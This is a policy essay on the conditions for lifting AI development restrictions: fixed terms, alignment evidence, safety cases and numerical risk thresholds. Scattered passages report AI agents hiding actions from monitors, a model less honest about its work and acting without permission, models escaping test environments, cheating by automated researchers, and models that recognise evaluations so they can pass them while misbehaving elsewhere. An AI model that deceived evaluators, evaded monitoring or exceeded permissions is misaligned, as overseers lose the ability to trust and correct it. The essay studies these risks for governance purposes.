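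On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from monitoring. They had found these flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, separate from the September repairs. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. News reports on the resumption mention no outside check of the September repairs. OpenAI could have submitted a safety case for the resumed training, a structured argument with evidence that it was acceptably safe, and let outsiders judge it before October 1.

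### Who wrote the conditions and who judged them

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the condition | The Garante, after talks with OpenAI | Nobody published one; officials and Anthropic negotiated | OpenAI |
| When | 12 days after the order | During the restriction | Around the start of the pause |
| Indicator | Whether seven measures were in place | Officials' concern about jailbreaks | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |
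| Threshold | All seven | None published | None stated |
| Who judged | The Garante | The US government | OpenAI |
| Main evidence | A letter from OpenAI | Talks with Anthropic and its promises | OpenAI's own tests |
| Effect | Suspended the order while the inquiry continued | Ended the license requirement | Training resumed |
| Could an outsider have known in advance what would suffice? | Largely, once the list was public | No | No |

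In each case the restricted company supplied most of the evidence. That was tolerable in Italy because the Garante had reserved the right to intervene again if OpenAI's measures proved inadequate, and it could have blocked the service within days. A treaty organization that raised a compute cap too early would find the mistake harder to correct, because developers would already have trained larger models and other people might have copied the weights. It would therefore need to check developers' evidence much more carefully than the Garante checked OpenAI's letter.

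The Italian case offers some support for Finke's recommendation to work out the conditions after a restriction has begun. The Garante worked out its conditions in 12 days, but it asked only for notices, forms and an age gate, which OpenAI already knew how to build. Nobody could yet write a similar list for aligning superintelligence. The export control shows a risk of setting conditions later. Until they exist, the restricted party has to negotiate with whoever can end the restriction, and may have to accept demands that go beyond the original danger.

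## Elapsed time as the condition

Governments could avoid that kind of bargaining by tying a restriction to a date agreed in advance. The restriction can end on that date, as under a sunset clause. The parties can meet on that date to review a restriction that otherwise stays in force, as members of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would every three years. Or the date can be an outer limit, with the restriction ending sooner if some other condition is met. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this last form for some of its restrictions, which were to end on a set date or on a finding by inspectors, "whichever is earlier".

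When the parties disagree, an automatic end date favors those who want the restriction lifted, while a review favors those who want to keep it. An outer time limit also rewards stalling, since a country can leave the other condition unmet and wait for the deadline.

A set date for lifting restrictions will arrive however dangerous AI still is, so people who propose one have to assume that something useful will have happened by then. Usually they hope that researchers will have made AI safer, or that employers, courts and governments will have adapted to it, but waiting doesn't ensure either. People adapt to AI largely by using it, and a cap would keep them from using more capable systems. Restrictions can also become harder to enforce over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that AI chips will spread to more places and that better training methods, once known, are almost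 impossible to take back.

### Six months to several decades

The best-known proposal called for the shortest pause. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols in that time, but no major laboratory paused. Six months might have been enough to write the protocols, but hardly enough to learn whether they worked on models that nobody had built.

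Finke suggests five years, so that a new organization has time to propose proper conditions. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and several colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while governments build institutions to manage it. Scher and colleagues set no end date in their draft, but they forecast that alignment research could take decades.

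The lengths differ mainly because these people have different tasks in mind. None of them could base a number on a measured rate of safety progress, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed cap on training compute allows more effective compute each year. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the increase over five years is 3^5, or 243-fold. A run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs so far have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would by then allow models comparable to today's largest. At a sixfold yearly gain, the five-year increase is 7,776-fold, and the cap would allow models well beyond today's largest.

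The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on one capability scale and compares their scores with their training compute and release dates. At a fixed amount of compute, scores at the frontier rose by about 0.297 points a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, so a year of progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. For the models with the most efficient methods, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

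Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only models that used less compute than any earlier model to reach a given capability. This measure is relevant to a cap set below the frontier, because developers under the cap would begin by catching up with larger models.

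All these estimates are weak. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and models soon score so high on a benchmark that it can't measure further progress. Some of the methods also assume that all labs have equally good algorithms at any one time, which Epoch AI calls clearly false.

A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that loosens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most measured progress comes from methods like this, developers get it only by making their runs larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that the gains would have been much smaller without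 more FLOP. From these results, Epoch AI calculates a gain of only 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP.

That figure depends on extrapolating from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap. For instance, they could use existing large models to produce training material for smaller ones, unless the research ban prohibited this. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train.

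The table applies several of these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Basis | Equivalent of the cap after five years, in today's FLOP | Time until the cap admits the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as calculated by Epoch AI | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | Estimate cited by Scher and colleagues | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
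| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^29 | 2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 7.8 × 10^32 | 1.1 years |

The highest rate can't plausibly last five years. If it did, a single H100 could by then match today's 10^24 FLOP run in about a second. Even at threefold a year, a fixed cap without limits on research would lose much of its effect well before a twenty-year term ended.

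Governments could instead lower the cap each year to keep effective compute constant, but such a cap would be harder to verify than one in FLOP. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the cap would fall after 4.2 years to 10^22 FLOP, which the 16 H100s that anyone may keep undeclared could perform in a week. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters. The parties would also have to agree on the rate of progress. After five years, a cap adjusted for sixfold annual progress would be 32 times lower than one adjusted for threefold. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

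A cap that loosens still slows development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold with one. The problem is the sudden jump when the cap expires. After five years, a developer who went from a 10^24 FLOP training run to a 10^26 FLOP run would gain a factor of 100 at once, on top of five years of better methods. The longer the term, the more chips and methods could accumulate for that first run.

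### Why states choose fixed terms

States still often choose fixed terms. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that most have a finite duration. In her book *The Continent of International Law*, the share is just over half for environmental agreements and over 80 percent for economic ones.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed-term promise can be more credible than a permanent one when the parties don't know how the agreement will affect them. Her main example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and stabilize prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand. One side or the other would have rejected a permanent division, but everyone could gain from keeping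 to a temporary one. The members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models this formally and applies the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's first term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. So a fixed term can also lead to a permanent agreement once the parties have seen how the agreement works. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* finds that, besides uncertainty, the existing legal and institutional environment significantly affects how long a term the parties choose.

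The coffee case is relevant to the latecomers' complaint about a freeze on AI. A country that trails in AI might refuse an open-ended cap but accept the same cap for five years if it could then renegotiate its position. During those years, governments would also learn how well inspections work and what they give up under the restrictions.

The comparison is weaker on danger. By living under an agreement, the states in Koremenos's 2001 model learn how it divides its gains. Living under a cap would not show them whether a superintelligence is safe. The consequences of failing to renew also differ. Coffee exporters who failed to agree on new quotas risked lower prices, and could negotiate again the next year.

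### When further delay stops paying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how long a delay should last by finding the launch date that would give people alive today the most expected years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years through advances in medicine. He also assumes that if a launch fails, everyone dies at once.

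Write m₀ for today's yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year as safety research advances. With r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds, and then by 1,400 years. The best delay is

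t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that is negative. It follows that waiting stops paying once the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about as much as the year's wait would cost in ordinary deaths. The last column below comes from this expression, and the delays come from Bostrom's paper.

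| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Remaining risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

These figures show that the right length for a fixed term depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and governments choose five years. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, about 30 percent remains at the end of the term. If research halves it each year, less than 2 percent remains. The term would end more than four years too early in the first case and about a year too late in the second.

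Bostrom is willing to accept a 19 percent chance of universal death because he counts only people alive today and assumes they stand to gain more than a thousand years each. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. Anyone who also counts future generations would wait much longer, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Even for people alive today, the best delay depends on how they value the distant future. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero if all years count equally, but 29 years if people discount future years at 3 percent annually.

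The model also compares the harm from lifting the restriction too early with the harm from lifting it too late. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, each person loses about 34 expected years of life if the restriction is lifted after five years rather than on the best date. If it is lifted too late by the same margin, each person loses about 22. Scher and colleagues assume a much larger difference because they give extinction much more weight than the deaths that occur during a delay.

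Bostrom's more elaborate versions count against a fixed-term compute cap. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. A compute cap imposes the delay earlier, when he thinks it achieves less. In another version, developers test the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, which a date set in advance doesn't allow.

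### Preparing for the expiry date

Finke raises two objections to a fixed term. Developers who expect the restrictions to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare, and the renewal date would give everyone with a stake in the outcome a time to apply pressure. Finke offers no evidence for either effect, but both are plausible. By Finke's figures, a company can build a large data center in 4 to 12 months, so a five-year term would leave ample time to build one.

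Inspectors who track chips would at least see much of this preparation. Governments could limit how many chips developers accumulate, though Finke points out that extra restrictions would make the agreement harder to enforce. Developers would also prepare for any other condition they expected to meet, so a date mainly gives them certainty about when to be ready. Companies could lobby whichever government holds the veto even if there were no date. A known date also lets supporters of the restriction organize and researchers finish their tests before the decision.

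The harder problem is that the restriction may expire while the danger is unchanged. When New START expired after the single extension it allowed, the United States and Russia still had the long-range nuclear weapons it had limited.

If the date triggers a review instead of ending the restrictions, they won't lapse automatically, but they are more likely to stay in place needlessly. Bostrom worries that a temporary halt could become permanent as people decide at each deadline to wait a little longer, especially if an international body has wide discretion over timing. Governments could reduce both risks by renewing the restrictions for a year at a time and publishing a reason for each renewal. That reason would have to rest on evidence about AI, because the date alone provides none.

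## Evidence that alignment works

The most direct reason to lift restrictions would be a technique that reliably makes AI systems do what their developers intend. A treaty might therefore raise the compute cap once scientists have "verified" such a technique. For a training method that stops a model from lying to its users, "verified" could mean researchers have shown that the method worked on the model they tested, that it works on a class of similar models, or that it will work on models nobody has built yet.

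A condition for lifting a cap on training compute must address whether an alignment technique will work on future models, because a higher cap lets developers train new ones. At first, inspectors can test the technique on similar existing models. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors considering a cap of 10^25 FLOP could test models trained with roughly that much compute. Existing models will become poorer substitutes as algorithms improve, because a 10^25 FLOP training run will produce more capable models. Eventually, inspectors may have no comparable existing model to test.

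Alignment test results can fail to carry over even from one version of a model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI's tests were useful for judging the finished model, but a regulator who had approved it in advance based on its predecessor's scores would have made a mistake.

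The table gives a draft clause for each kind of evidence, written for a treaty that would raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | The cap rises when... | Broadest claim this would support |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral evaluations | Models trained with the technique misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios, on both public and secret tests | It works on the tested models and probably on similar ones |
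| Adversarial testing | Paid testers spend 30,000 hours attacking a model and never obtain a prohibited output | That model withstands that much effort |
| Interpretability | Inspectors can explain all of a model's outputs from a complete list of the concepts it uses | That model behaves well for reasons people understand |
| Mathematical guarantee | A computer confirms a proof that no system of a defined class can produce a prohibited output | It works on every system in the class, including future ones |
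| Track record | For five years, researchers correctly predict how their techniques will perform on models they have not used | It carries over to new models about as different as those in the record |
| Safety case | Outside reviewers accept a written argument that a planned training run is safe | That run is acceptably safe in its stated setting |

### Behavioral evaluations

A behavioral evaluation tests a model in many situations and counts how often it misbehaves. Some evaluations use fixed questions with known answers. In others, an AI auditor talks to the model and a grader scores the transcript.

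Researchers can now improve the results of such tests quickly and cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, made-up facts and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results.

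Their score depended on how far each method moved the model toward a perfect result on three to five public benchmarks. For one benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that improves from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark therefore scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

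For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those steps are about the right size for a gradual rise in the cap, because ten times the compute allows roughly 3.2 times as many weights if developers increase the training data in proportion. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion weights, and the larger ones already existed, so this is evidence about a class of models.

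In another experiment, closer to the problem of aligning future models, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 percent on their alignment measure, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The researchers, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

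This is good news for alignment but awkward for a pass/fail condition. If developers can raise their scores on named benchmarks within two days, they could meet a condition based on those benchmarks almost as soon as governments published it. When the automated researchers trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Inspectors would therefore need several tests, some of them secret. They should also base the threshold on the remaining failures rather than the improvement, because a model that goes from 20 to 60 percent closes half the gap but still fails 40 percent of the time.

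Inspectors would also have to count every attempt, because a company with billions of dollars at stake could resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of it was this kind of resubmission.

Evaluations also miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when employees used it, although it had been through the company's existing evaluations. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A treaty that lists specific tests would need a way to add new ones, and whoever controlled the additions could also use them to delay lifting the restrictions.

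### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people try to make the system misbehave. Finke suggests a condition in which well-paid testers get a fixed number of hours to try. Finke bases this on the 3,000-hour exercise in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which no tester succeeded on all ten test cases.

The 3,000-hour result depended heavily on the definition of success. Testers obtained harmful output in many individual cases, so the system would have failed a clause that prohibited any harmful output. It would have passed a clause that counted only attacks that worked on all ten cases.

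A budget of hours is easy to verify because inspectors can check the testers' contracts and logs. But it measures effort, not skill, and 3,000 hours is very little for a public product, which would get that much in an afternoon if a thousand users each tried for three hours. Attackers can also use AI agents, so a budget that seems demanding when governments sign the treaty may be trivial a few years later.

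Passing would mainly show that outsiders can't easily misuse the system. Developers can make misuse difficult with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, even if the model behind them has goals nobody intended.

### Explaining or proving what a model will do

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its outputs. Many of them look for features, the distinct concepts that make up its computation. Finke's version of the condition would require researchers to be able to explain the outputs of a model above a given level of capability with a complete set of intelligible features. To test this, inspectors could ask researchers to predict the model's responses to new questions using only the features. Explaining 99 percent of the responses would not be enough if the dangerous ones were in the remaining 1 percent.

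Finke finds no agreed, precise version of this test that could serve as a condition. Developers already monitor models' internal activity for the narrower purpose of flagging anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect this activity each time a model generates a token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The detectors can raise an alarm even if no one can explain the model as a whole.

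A mathematical guarantee would be stronger evidence. As Finke describes it, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that researchers use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm a model has learned, write the safety requirements in a formal language, and have a computer prove that the algorithm meets them. They would distribute the proof with the code so that anyone could check it before running the system. Even proofs that are very hard to find can be easy to check, which would suit rivals who don't trust each other's laboratories.

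Stating what to prove is difficult. Engineers might prove that a program never opens a network connection, but "never deceives a user" has no agreed mathematical definition. A proof about harm in the real world would also need a mathematical description of the world, and an error in that description could invalidate the guarantee. Finke would want the guarantee to cover systems that could deliver a large part of AI's economic benefits, since a proof about a very simple system would not justify lifting the cap. Finke cites Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) for a broader overview of such methods, but notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as unachievable.

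### A record of correct predictions

Scher and colleagues want a years-long record of solved alignment problems. Such a record would be better evidence about future models if it consisted of predictions. Researchers would publish a technique and predict how well it will work on the next generation of models, and someone else would test it. Chen and colleagues similarly propose training an AI to forecast the failures of each model generation from what was known about the previous one.

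A cap would leave few new generations of models on which to test predictions. Governments could set aside some of the existing models above the cap for these tests. Researchers would develop an alignment technique on smaller models, then predict how it will perform on the larger ones before getting access to them. Repeated success would be the best experimental evidence that such techniques will work on future models, although a superintelligence might differ from today's largest models far more than those differ from small ones.

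The record in 2026 is poor so far. OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model in July, and the next version of Astra was less honest than the previous one.

Automated researchers could build up a record much faster, but perhaps a misleading one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. They argue that even if the AI isn't sabotaging the work, its research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, which would leave developers wrongly confident. Much alignment research is hard to check, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that have public benchmarks. Solving many more problems of that kind would not show that automated researchers can be trusted with problems that are hard to check.

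### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. Because a case covers a particular system in a particular setting, it is better suited to permitting one training run than to raising the cap for everyone.

OpenAI moved toward safety cases after its models broke out of their test environments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines don't cover how people use the model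 after training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

The procedure is more specific than anything in the draft treaty. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by 卜, a different member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and writes a report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a discovery undermines the case.

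A treaty could adopt most of this, but it would have to change who holds the veto. OpenAI's reviewers are its own executives, who are responsible for both safety and the company's progress. The guidelines also don't specify how strong an argument must be, so reviewers in Washington and Beijing could disagree about the same case.

So far, these arguments rest more on containment than on alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, it relies heavily on isolating models from the internet and monitoring them. A developer could therefore make a good safety case for a closely guarded training run without claiming to have solved alignment.

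### Resuming after a failed evaluation

Well before these incidents, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a rule for resuming development. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find software vulnerabilities or design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models, and notify other developers, who would do the same. They would resume once the model had been analyzed, safeguards were in place, and it reached a safety threshold.

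Alaga and Schuett don't specify that threshold, but they suggest setting it higher than the one that triggered the pause and using more demanding and more varied evaluations. This is sensible because a developer who has trained a model to pass the tests it failed learns little by repeating them.

Deciding when to resume development requires some different tests from deciding when to pause it. A model that can find software vulnerabilities will usually still be able to after its developer adds safeguards. If that ability triggered the pause, repeating the capability test would keep the model paused forever, so inspectors would need to test whether the safeguards work.

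The proposal has four versions, which differ in who decides whether to resume: each developer, the developers collectively, a shared auditor, or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising and would accept purely voluntary pauses only as a stopgap. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was voluntary. Alaga and Schuett concede that whoever decides will need discretion, and that a developer that is behind might welcome a pause to catch up. That developer would have the same reason to oppose resuming.

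### A model that recognizes tests

Using test results as evidence of alignment assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, inspectors will see it misbehave in 0.5 percent of them (0.10 × 0.05), and it will meet a 1 percent limit. If it recognizes every test, it will meet any limit. Further training could lower the measured rate by improving the model's behavior or by making it better at spotting tests, and inspectors couldn't tell which from the score.

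Inspectors who knew how often the model recognized tests could correct the measured rate of misbehavior by dividing it by the share of tests the model failed to recognize. But when the model recognizes most tests, a small error in that share can make the corrected rate very inaccurate. If the model recognized 99 percent of tests and inspectors believed it recognized 95 percent, they would estimate that it misbehaves 2 percent of the time when the true rate is 10 percent.

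OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize tests and setting thresholds that would block them, The Indian Express reports. Chen and colleagues likewise rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of evaluation. Evaluators can look for recognition in the reasoning that models write out as they work, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it there. OpenAI wants to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that reward models in training, so that models don't learn to disguise it. In a proposal on November 30, the company said models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wants the criteria for passing the first of several capability thresholds to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

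A mathematical proof of alignment would hold even for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because the proof would cover every input, including those outside tests. Complete interpretability would also work, since inspectors could find the feature that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the behavior changes. They might miss that feature if their list of features were incomplete. Neither method is available for frontier models today.

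The available evidence is less reliable. Adversarial testers can use a product through ordinary accounts, which makes them harder to distinguish from real users. A track record is more informative if it includes incidents in everyday use, but a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would leave a clean record. A safety case remains sound to the extent that it relies on barriers rather than the model's good behavior. But OpenAI tests its barriers partly by having its strongest models try to break out, and a model that recognized the test could hold back, so human attackers would have to check the barriers too.

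Barriers also protect people only while the model stays behind them. A government that raised the cap because developers could contain larger models would still need separate grounds for letting anyone release those models or connect them to the internet.

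## Numerical limits on risk

Even with good evidence about a model, governments would have to decide how much remaining danger to accept. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants face the same decision, and many of them set a numerical limit on risk. A treaty could let the compute cap rise once the estimated chance of a catastrophe falls below a stated level. In principle, no condition could be more accurate, because it would be based directly on the danger. But governments would have to agree on the level, and somebody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

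### What other industries accept

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which cites a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the upper limit on a person's risk of death at 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Above these limits, HSE normally rules out an activity whatever its benefits. Below 1 in a million per year, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. In between, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

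The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals in 1986 that define acceptable reactor risk relative to other risks. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant. If other accidents killed 1 in 2,000 people a year, the goal would allow reactor accidents to kill at most 1 in 2 million. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles.

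A more famous nuclear figure is one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* shows that the commissioners adopted this figure on a trial basis in 1983 and left it out of the 1986 statement. In 1990 they brought it back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

A limit on individual risk takes no account of how many people die at once, so some regulators add a limit for large accidents. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Under the Dutch formula for hazardous facilities, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains, the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people should not exceed 10^-3/N^2. The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year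 for 10 or more deaths, and 1 in 10 million a year for 100 or more.

These limits leave room for judgment. HSE derived its 50-death limit from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from those plants just tolerable after some improvements, so the limit reflects a political decision about plants that people already lived beside. No government has made a comparable decision about AI. About 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites later turned out to exceed HSE's limit. Dutch officials may approve a facility that exceeds their limit, but they must give reasons for any approval, including for facilities below the limit.

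### Extending the limits to everyone on Earth

The worst fear about AI is that it could kill everyone, about 8 billion people. Putting that number into the Dutch formula gives

10^-3 / (8 × 10^9)^2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^-23 a year

At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe over a period as long as the age of the universe would be about 1 in 5 trillion.

The British limit is a single point, so extending it requires an assumption about larger accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, assumes that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. On a chart with logarithmic scales, this is a line with a slope of −1. It gives

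(1/5,000) × 50 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^-12 a year

The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

| Starting point | Slope | Highest yearly chance of killing 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | None | 10^-4 |
| HSE's 50-death limit | −1 | 1.3 × 10^-12 |
| HSE's 50-death limit | −2 | 7.8 × 10^-21 |
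| Dutch limit for hazardous facilities | −2 | 1.6 × 10^-23 |

Changing the slope of the British line from −1 to −2 makes the limit 160 million times stricter. The slope expresses how much worse it is for 1,000 people to die in one accident than in 1,000 separate ones. At −1 the two are equally bad, and at −2 the single accident is much worse. No experiment can show which slope is right, and officials choose differently even within one country. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch industrial policy gives extra weight to large death tolls, while Dutch cost-benefit studies of flood defenses count each death equally. The Dutch guide value for transporting dangerous goods, in Staatsblad (2013), also has a slope of −2 but allows ten times as much risk as the facility rule.

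The first row of the table has no slope because its limit does not depend on the size of the accident. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. HSE's individual limit would then permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. Negotiators could therefore find an established rule to support almost any limit between 10^-4 and 10^-23.

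The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar calculation in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), in response to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. He started from British policy on radioactive waste, which does not accept a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. Extending this policy to a world population of 6 billion gave a limit of about 10^-15 a year. Counting the future people who would never be born lowered it to 10^-22. A negotiator who cares about future generations could therefore demand a limit ten million times stricter without disputing the slope.

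There are good reasons not to take these figures literally. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam. The limits also leave out the dangers that AI might reduce. Kent cites an estimate that the chance of an asteroid 10 kilometers wide hitting the Earth is 10^-8 a year. If such an impact would kill everyone, an AI system that reduced this risk by a tenth of a percent would prevent more deaths on average than the −1 line would allow it to cause. But HSE also thinks that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Someone who puts extinction in that category would not accept any number as a condition for lifting restrictions.

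### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI give an example of a risk threshold for AI: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They contrast this with a capability threshold, which states what a system must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test, but a capability threshold by itself doesn't show how much harm to expect.

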